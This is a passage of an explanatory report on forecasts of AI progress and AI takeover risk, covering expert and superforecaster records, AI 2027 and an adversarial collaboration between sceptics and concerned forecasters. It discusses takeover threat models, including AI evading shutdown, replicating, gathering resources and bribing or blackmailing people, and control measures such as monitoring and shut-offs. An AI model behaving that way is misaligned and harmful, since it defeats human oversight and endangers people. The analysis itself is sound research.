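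The panel has repeatedly underestimated AI progress on questions with clear answers. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. The result looks less dramatic in absolute terms, since GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 problems. Earlier models had together already solved three, according to a note beneath the institute's post.

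Something similar happened in spring 2026 with METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At the time, the best system had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

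The panelists have responded to this evidence, the superforecasters more than the experts. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP twice asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity ranks at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Both groups now give an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree AGI exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date for it is 2047 and the experts' is 2050.

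LEAP has also asked experts how likely AI is to cause the death of more than 10% of humanity, without assuming any particular speed of progress. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). These experts have tended to underestimate the technology, but they don't dismiss the risk.

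### How *AI 2027* compares with events

The most prominent forecasts on the concerned side instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) laid out a detailed path to superhuman AI, with the stated aim of predictive accuracy. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), written by some of the same team in early 2026, estimates that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months.

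The forecasters graded their own work and could have been generous, but the numbers they published made their predictions look too aggressive. Some of the shortfall came from a poor starting estimate. The AI Futures Project explains that its authors wrote the scenario before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, so they assumed that AI was already speeding up programming more than it was in early 2025. Revenue at AI companies, however, has been higher than the scenario predicted.

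The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, but their median dates were somewhat later. It would therefore also be unfair to treat 2027 as the date by which they thought it would probably exist. Events can move more slowly than a scenario written around the most likely year without its authors' overall forecast being badly wrong.

Their later forecasts have moved towards earlier dates. These forecasts are for the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moves from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the change came from new measurements and part from a judgement call. He had assumed that an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks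 that take a human three years, and he lowered this to one year because a new model had impressed him. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows what task length is required, or whether any finite length would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, and their dates have become slightly earlier again.

Two outside reviews from autumn 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about who has been right. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, which had predicted slower progress than occurred. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. When a company leader promised a development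 in six months, six to 18 months would have been a good estimate.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to judging forecasts by benchmarks. He used data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and found that systems complete much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends imply. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. His data include little or nothing from Anthropic, which hadn't released comparable detail, and five months is a short period for a trend. But if he is right, a forecaster who got every benchmark wrong could still have been roughly right about what AI can do at work.

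Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that some forecasters overestimated benchmark progress that year, though its author thinks they should not change their views much as a result. It also points out that people can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they may think high scores mean less. How much high scores mean is an important difference between the views of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and those of the founders of Mechanize. Faster benchmark progress is therefore strong evidence against a sceptic's reasoning only if that sceptic had expected benchmarks to move slowly.

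### What an error about speed does to a takeover estimate

Even a forecaster who was badly wrong about speed may have a reasonable estimate of takeover, because that estimate combines two judgements:

chance of takeover = chance of powerful AI × chance of takeover if powerful AI exists

The numbers below are invented to show how this works. Nobody in the literature has given them as a forecast.

| Forecaster | Powerful AI by 2100 | Takeover if it exists | Takeover by 2100 |
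|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, before | 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Sceptic, now certain that powerful AI is coming | 100% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Concerned forecaster, before | 90% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Concerned forecaster, now expecting slower progress | 60% | 25% | 15% |

Raising the sceptic's probability of powerful AI to 100%, the maximum, only doubles her estimate of takeover. For a forecaster who already gives powerful AI an 80% chance, as LEAP's superforecasters roughly do for AGI, the same change would multiply the takeover estimate by only 1.25. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 experiment also mostly expected powerful AI by 2100, so an error about the speed of AI progress cannot explain much of the gap between their 0.12% estimate and the concerned group's 20%.

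Epoch AI, for example, assumed much faster growth in spending than either XPT group did, yet leading figures there still think a violent takeover is unlikely.

By the same reasoning, concerned forecasters can be wrong about timing without having to change their risk estimates much. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that misaligned AI leads to human extinction at 10% to 30%. At 65% of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. That 18-month delay would barely change the probability of extinction this century unless people used the time well.

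That exception points to a weakness in the simple multiplication. If powerful AI arrives sooner, governments and developers have less time to prepare, so takeover may be more likely even given that such AI exists. The LEAP experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 10% after rapid progress and 2% after slow progress, which gives some idea of the size of this effect. Rapid progress means that powerful AI exists by 2030, so the 10% is already a risk given powerful AI. If there were still a 70% chance of powerful AI by 2100 after slow progress, and all of the 2% risk came from such systems, the risk given powerful AI would be 2% ÷ 70%, or about 2.9%. The risk after rapid progress would then be about 3.5 times as high.

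Applying that increase to the invented sceptic raises her 0.4% to 1.4%, seven times her original estimate. A policymaker should care about a change that large. But her estimate would still be far below the concerned forecaster's, and the 70% is a guess.

Errors about speed and errors about takeover could also have a common cause. Someone who expected AI to fail at Olympiad mathematics because she generally doubts AI's abilities might also underestimate how well it could hack, plan or manipulate people. If she was wrong because she underestimated spending, she has less reason to revise her view of takeover. The written reasons for a forecast are therefore more informative here than its score, since either mistake could lead to the same 2.3% forecast for an Olympiad gold.

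### Whether forecasting skill transfers

The case for trusting superforecasters begins with their record on other subjects. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found in 2015 that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. In the XPT, superforecasters were as accurate as specialists in the specialists' own subjects, and both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Superforecasters have also changed their minds about AI faster than the LEAP experts have. People who weigh evidence well and notice mistakes quickly seem like sensible people to ask about an unfamiliar danger.

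The year 2100 is about 27,000 days away, some 90 times as far ahead as the forecasts studied by Mellers and colleagues. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) gives two reasons to doubt that short-term skill carries over to such long periods. First, forecasters improve by making predictions and finding out whether they were right, which they can't do over such periods. Second, some habits that work for predicting next month, such as expecting things to change more slowly than people think, may fail over the next 50 years.

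AI progress may be hard to forecast even over short periods. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI an anomaly because the best forecasters underestimate it year after year while doing well in other fields. In summer 2026, for instance, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, that year. Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, counts this forecast among their failures.

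He also warns that skill at ordinary forecasts may not extend to conditional ones, such as the chance of takeover if powerful AI exists. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Human superforecasters may not have the same weakness.

Forecasters with good short-term records still disagree widely about the risk from AI. Some AI systems now match superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of short-term questions. In September 2026 the institute asked four leading models for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. Their median was 12.3% by 2100, against 5% for the LEAP experts, which gives anyone who defers to short-term records alone some reason to prefer the higher number. But the models also disagreed with each other, and their answers for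 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Human forecasters with strong records disagree too. Samotsvety, a team with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, once put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, far above the typical XPT superforecaster's estimate.

Overall, a good record on other forecasting questions seems to be a weak guide to who is right about whether powerful AI would take over. Good forecasters probably deserve some extra trust for careful reasoning, but they earned their scores on very different questions. The specialists have no record on takeover either. They have predicted AI benchmark results better, which justifies listening to them more about when powerful AI will arrive, but only slightly more about what it would do.

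The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If it happens, it would be another serious miss for the superforecasters, but again mainly about how fast AI progresses.

Forecasts of AI takeover seldom come with a date close enough to check, but Paul Christiano recently made one that does. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports Christiano's prediction that AI is on course for very rapid progress, with a potential takeover within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz considers loss of control in 2027 a realistic possibility but unlikely, and worries that some people are overreacting to recent news. A year without a takeover would count against Christiano's forecast, but how much depends on the probability he had in mind, and "potential" could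 mean 5% or 50%.

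## The experiment that brought sceptical and concerned forecasters together

Since short-term accuracy doesn't settle who is right about takeover, another approach is to ask both sides what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did this in April and May 2023, when it paid 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts to spend eight weeks reading, arguing and forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They learned each other's arguments well, but their forecasts ended almost as far apart as they began. The experiment is therefore more useful for understanding why the two sides disagree than for estimating the risk.

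### How the two groups worked together

Social scientists call this method adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes it as a way to resolve scientific conflicts: researchers with clashing models design studies together to test their competing predictions. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the two groups to look for cruxes that would mostly resolve by 2030.

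The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields, came from the XPT. Each had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had impressed the organisers or other participants with good reasoning. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the XPT had moved neither side much.

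For the concerned group, the researchers wanted people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, such as staff at Epoch AI. Several members of this group also had strong public track records in short-term forecasting.

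The sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from Open Philanthropy, a British government research agency and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The rest of the debate took place on a private forum. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

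The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions and asked participants to spend ten minutes forecasting each one. They also asked them to spend about an hour on each of four more detailed questions.

### How little the forecasts moved

| Group | Median at the start | Range at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
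|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because concerned participants became less worried. Six of them lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. However, three of the six said they did so because of the political response to AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were paying more attention to the risks than these three had expected. The three might well have changed their minds without the project.

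Only one of the six cited something that sounds like a lesson from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not count as one, and so had not necessarily become more optimistic.

The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, so the rise in the median is not evidence of growing concern.

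The strict definition of catastrophe explains part of the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1%, about ten times their figure for existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median was 32%, still 32 times the sceptics', so the groups disagreed about much more than whether a few people would survive.

### Whether misunderstanding explains the gap

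The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement: the groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer term, or had differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

Misunderstanding explains the disagreement in this experiment poorly, though it was a plausible explanation after the XPT. In a final survey, participants listed the three best arguments for each side, and the two groups largely agreed on what those were. The sceptics' case was that extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for concern are mostly theoretical. The concerned group's case was that AI is advancing quickly, nobody knows how to make powerful systems pursue the goals people intend, and competition discourages developers from being careful.

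A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned view left out an argument concerned participants had made, that human survival would require many things to go right. Sceptics were more likely to mention precaution, the idea that even an unlikely disaster deserves attention if it would be bad enough. Some of them may have thought the concerned group was warning about a remote danger, when many in that group thought catastrophe was the default outcome.

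People can also summarise an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side still misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against this explanation "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion, but "moderate" seems more accurate for a survey of 22 people.

### How much one answer can change one person's mind

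To test the second explanation, the researchers needed to measure how useful each crux was. They used value of information (VOI), which is how much learning the answer to a question is expected to change one forecaster's estimate. VOI is low for a dramatic event that she thinks will almost certainly not happen, and for a likely event that would barely affect her estimate.

Suppose her current estimate of catastrophe is p and she gives the crux a probability of c. Her estimate would become p₁ if the crux happens and p₀ if it doesn't. The researchers measure the distance between an old estimate p and a new estimate q by a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

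D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

VOI is the average distance she expects to move:

VOI = c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p)

With base-10 logarithms, this formula gives the values Rosenberg and colleagues publish for their examples. They chose a logarithmic measure because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a change from 15% to 18%.

Consider again the concerned participant at 25% who gives a crux a 20% chance of happening. If it happens she would move to 6.2%, a distance of 0.0536. If it doesn't she would move to 29.7%, a distance of only 0.0025. Her VOI is:

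0.20 × 0.0536 + 0.80 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0127

That number means little without a comparison. The most informative question possible is whether AI causes the catastrophe, because the answer would move her all the way to 0% or 100%. For someone at 25%, that question has a VOI of 0.244, so the crux is about 5.2% as informative. The same calculation works for a sceptic at 1%:

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
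|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 25% | 1% |
| If the crux happens (20% chance) | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| If it does not happen (80% chance) | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Highest possible VOI | 0.244 | 0.0243 |
| Share of the highest possible | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The sceptic's crux has a lower VOI but removes a larger share of her uncertainty, because she was nearly certain to begin with. The researchers chose these examples to match the typical participant's own best question, which removed a median of 5.29% of uncertainty in the concerned group and 9.53% among the sceptics. Both figures may be too high, because the best of more than 30 mostly hasty forecasts will sometimes be a careless guess.

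Many questions were useless. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the project's public package of data and code, gives the example of a sceptic with the alias Eve. She put the chance of catastrophe at 3% and the chance of a cyberattack that killed or injured at least 100 people at 15%. Her estimate of catastrophe would stay at 3% whether or not the attack happened, so the question had a value of information (VOI) of zero for her.

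Some of the group medians were:

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Concerned estimate if yes / no | Sceptics' estimate if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimates have halved | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
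| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Superforecasters give a chance above 90% that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

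Each figure is a separate median, often from a different forecaster, so the figures in a row may not average out as one person's would.

For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would learn nothing from a change of mind among alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue intended goals. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign of new evidence, rather than planning to defer to them. If so, the answers show whom each group trusts, but not what the evidence would be.

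The groups' other top questions did not overlap either. The concerned group cared most about alignment research, dangerous capabilities and war. The sceptics cared more about lethal technology and real cases of AI seeking power, such as an AI swinging an election on its own initiative. Faster economic growth, political polarisation over AI and compulsory testing of AI models made no difference to the median member of either group.

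### Why the best shared crux closed so little of the gap

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together. The researchers therefore also calculated the value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much learning the answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people's estimates. It is negative if the gap is expected to widen.

To measure the disagreement between estimates a and b, one adds the distances in both directions:

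J(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement expected once the answer is known:

VOD = J now − [w × J if yes + (1 − w) × J if no]

Here w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux. The researchers convert each probability into odds, take the geometric mean of the two odds, and convert the result back into a probability.

The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". One of the two versions of this question did the most to reduce disagreement in 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. Evidence on AI behaviour since 2023 bears directly on this question.

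Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with the pair with the median result. Blake, a sceptic, put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.20%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
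| Chance that they do | 15% | 31.5% | |

The compromise probability for this pair is 22.17%. On the logarithmic measure, the expected disagreement falls by 5.35%. The researchers apply that percentage to the original 22.7 points and get 21.48. A plain weighted average of the two possible gaps gives nearly the same answer:

0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

A "yes" would widen this gap, since it would alarm Yael and hardly affect Blake. The gap is expected to narrow because a "no" is more likely and would make Yael less worried. The median sceptic would react to a "yes" more strongly than Blake, raising their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but gave a "yes" only a 1% chance.

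The effect is also small because a consistent forecaster can't expect her own estimate to rise or fall on average. If she did, she should change it now. So if Blake and Yael agreed on how likely the crux was, neither estimate would move on average, and the expected gap could not shrink. But Yael gives a "yes" a higher probability than the compromise figure, so using that figure lowers her average future estimate from 22.9% to about 21.9%, which accounts for essentially all the expected convergence.

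The same question would remove much more of the disagreement between a pair who differ more about its answer. Flint, a sceptic, gave it a 1% chance and Riley, from the concerned group, 55%. Learning the answer would remove about 23% of their disagreement. In an ideal case the researchers invented, two people at 1% and 40% both think explosive economic growth would make extinction 90% likely, and disagree only about whether that growth will come. Learning whether it will would remove over 99% of their disagreement. The researchers found no such crux for the typical pair.

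Some answers would probably drive the groups further apart. Riley, who started at 30%, would fall to 15% if the alignment researchers became much less worried and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001%, would stay there either way. Because both think the researchers probably won't change their minds, the expected gap grows from 30 points to about 33.

Different expectations about the next few years therefore explain little of the disagreement over 2100, at least when the questions are taken one at a time. The groups disagreed sharply about some near-term events, but the answers had too little effect on their estimates of catastrophe to explain much of the gap. Someone with a very low estimate must also consider a large increase unlikely. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to evidence that would raise her estimate to 1%.

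Several surprises together might have a much larger effect. For example, an AI is more likely to evade shutdown in a world where AI writes and releases better AI software without permission. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask what participants would think if both happened, so their results don't rule out that the two groups would converge much more after several alarming events.

### What the groups expect in the longer term

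Both groups expected AI to keep advancing. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never".

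The sceptics expected such a long delay for mostly practical reasons. Even an AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work might still need their help with many uncommon but important tasks, as self-driving cars have. It might also lack the physical skill to control resources, or run short of suitable training data. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, for instance because it cost too much or they chose not to. The concerned group put that chance at 4%.

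The groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and people rating their own lives below 4 out of 10 on average.

| Period | Concerned median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
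| At least one by 3023 | 40% | 30% |

Although the medians for separate periods don't add up to the medians for the whole period, they clearly show that concerned participants thought most of the danger would come this century, while sceptics spread it over many centuries.

The researchers conclude that different long-term expectations are an important part of the disagreement. But the question about 3023 covers a wider set of outcomes as well as a longer period, and much of the near-agreement comes from counting disasters that people could survive and recover from. Even before 2100, the groups' forecasts differed only about fivefold on this wider set, compared with more than a hundredfold on existential catastrophe. The groups remained far apart on the most extreme outcome, AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100. The concerned group's median was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%.

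The two groups also disagreed about economic growth. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no difference. Some reasoned that an AI able to produce so much growth would be dangerous, while others thought the growth would be a sign that people had managed to control the AI.

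### The four disagreements that remain

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to four disagreements: how soon AI will far exceed humans in every relevant field, what goals it will have, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

The two groups disagreed about how soon AI could become dangerous enough to cause extinction. Sceptics thought this would require scientific breakthroughs and much better robots, followed by years of slow adoption. Concerned participants thought developers could get there by extending and combining existing methods. They also expected human-level AI to speed up AI research, so much more capable systems would soon follow. They thought an AI wouldn't need robots because it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

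Forecasters disagreed about what share of an AI's possible goals would lead it to harm people, and sceptics said it was small. Blake observed that people kill cockroaches in their homes but would never bother to hunt down every last one. Other sceptics argued that deception and violence have serious downsides, and that systems trained on human data would probably absorb human values.

Concerned participants replied that an AI could be dangerous without hating people, because resources and freedom from interference would help it achieve almost any goal. One of them, Stella, argued that someone will eventually give a highly capable system an unlimited goal, and that a system made safe only by tight restrictions may be unable to stop it. The concerned group also worried that an AI could behave well in situations like those in its training but pursue other goals in new ones.

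Sceptics thought extinction unlikely even if an AI turned hostile, because people live in so many remote places and different conditions, which is why progress in lethal technology was one of their best cruxes. Riley answered that a system willing to kill 60% of humanity would have no reason to spare the rest. It might kill the survivors to prevent resistance, or as a side effect of taking land and energy for its own projects. The sceptics' argument is stronger against extinction than against takeover, because an AI could control the future while many people were still alive.

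The last driver of disagreement was how people would react. Sceptics expected early harms to provoke a strong response, and Blake credited humans with "a far stronger collective sense of self preservation" than the other side seemed to. Concerned participants pointed to the commercial and strategic rewards for moving quickly, and some thought the leading laboratories were already reckless. But three of them became less worried during the project because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than expected. Society's response may therefore matter more to the concerned group than the group's answers about individual policies suggested.

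### Different ways of reasoning about the future

The fourth explanation is that the groups disagreed about how to predict unusual events in general. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that predictions of rapid upheaval often fail. They distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out when humans reached new continents. They were more willing to follow a long argument to an outcome nobody had yet observed.

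Both sides made the same kind of argument about long chains of events. Sceptics said that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants said that many things must go right for it to survive. An invented example shows how much the choice of chain can matter. If extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 30% chance, its probability is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If survival requires five independent successes, each with a 90% chance, the probability of extinction is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Both calculations are correct, so the disagreement has to be about which chain describes the world better and whether its steps are independent.

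Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether the concerned group's preference for theory reflects a difference in worldview. One said that nobody could know without checking whether the group also trusts long arguments on other subjects, because it might be making an exception for an idea it is attached to. Another suggested that the preference comes from the position itself, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why the future will be different, while a sceptic can point to the past.

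A third reader went further and wrote that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, so one that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records probably isn't good enough. He added that AI safety researchers have a personal stake in the argument, since their work becomes enormously important if they are right, whereas superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%.

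This is a reasonable challenge to the concerned group, but the experiment supports it less than he suggests. The researchers chose the sceptics partly because they had stayed below 1% after months of debate in the XPT, so they were likely to remain unconvinced again. The sceptics also failed to persuade the concerned experts, some of whom had good forecasting records of their own.

### How far the results can be trusted

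FRI recruited people because they disagreed, so the headline figures of 0.12% and 20% do not estimate what superforecasters or AI experts in general believe. Each side had only 11 people, so one or two different recruits could have changed a median or the ranking of the cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues found that many of the cruxes were not reliably better than others once they allowed for chance.

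Open Philanthropy had an unusually large role for a funder. Its staff recommended or approved the experts on the concerned side and suggested reading for the sceptics. Under the rules for the main question, a panel of its researchers would also decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. The concerned group probably reflects the views of people in Open Philanthropy's network better than those of concerned experts elsewhere, though none of this shows that the funder influenced the results.

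The conditional forecasts are the least reliable part of the data. The researchers discarded 13 of them, about 2%, because they were logically inconsistent. They also asked participants twice how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. The concerned group's median estimate was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour. Individual answers after the longer period ranged from 6% to 90%. Participants may have imagined quite different events, and a disaster that frightens governments into action could plausibly lower the later risk.

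The best shared crux had a similar problem. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the wording of several criteria confusing. He noted that one criterion was much harder than the rest to meet for models built to run on specialised hardware, because it would take a team of human engineers. Some concerned participants thought a "yes" would be bad news because it would mean dangerous AI had arrived sooner, while others thought it would be good news because evaluators would have caught it in time.

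The definition of catastrophe also limits what the experiment can show about takeover. It excludes many takeovers and includes extinction caused by people misusing AI, so a participant's answer could be higher or lower than her estimate of the probability of takeover.

The participants made their forecasts in the spring of 2023, though FRI didn't publish the report until March 2024, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. Most of the cruxes resolve by 2030, when researchers can check whether participants change their estimates as they said they would.

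## Whether advanced AI would gain power slowly or quickly

The typical sceptic in the 2023 experiment expected very capable AI by 2100, but thought it would take centuries more for AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future. Such a long delay makes sense only if capability turns into power slowly, which would give people time to notice dangerous systems and restrain them before a takeover became possible. *AI 2027* forecasts a much shorter delay, because AI companies could use AI to speed up their own research long before anyone else had adapted.

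### From invention to everyday use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They divide the process into four steps:

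- **Invention:** researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
- **Innovation:** companies turn the methods into products.
- **Adoption:** a person, team or firm decides to use a product.
- **Diffusion:** use spreads through society, which may require firms to reorganise and laws and habits to change.

Narayanan's slide presentation of the same argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, uses programming as an example. The language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to build simple apps, and society might eventually adapt to software personalised for each user. Faster invention does little to speed up the later steps, where Narayanan and Kapoor think most of AI's benefits and risks arise.

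Their strongest evidence comes from uses where mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about 50 applications that guide decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. One reason for caution is that complex models can fail in ways their developers overlook. The health software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it did well in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its success in testing came from cases that doctors had already begun to treat.

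Practice in the real world also takes time. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human within hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but the process took over two decades because errors on real roads can kill people. Even harmless technologies spread slowly if they require new ways of working. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but American workers used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours.

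### Why greater capability might not bring uncontrollable power

Slow diffusion only delays a takeover unless something also keeps AI under control. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore make a separate argument about power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they compare AI with people who use AI. They think few real tasks resemble chess, where machines are so fast that people have nothing to add.

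Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction has held up so far, since AI has matched superforecasters on short-term questions but not clearly beaten them. The persuasion prediction looks weaker. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that donations are a weak test, because people often give to charity willingly.

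Many people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, assume that very capable systems will acquire great power, so they concentrate on giving those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI systems from acquiring that power, through measures such as regular audits, live monitoring, automatic shut-offs and limiting each system's access to what its task requires. They also expect businesses to filter out bad systems through ordinary caution. If a robot told to quickly fetch paperclips ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a factory.

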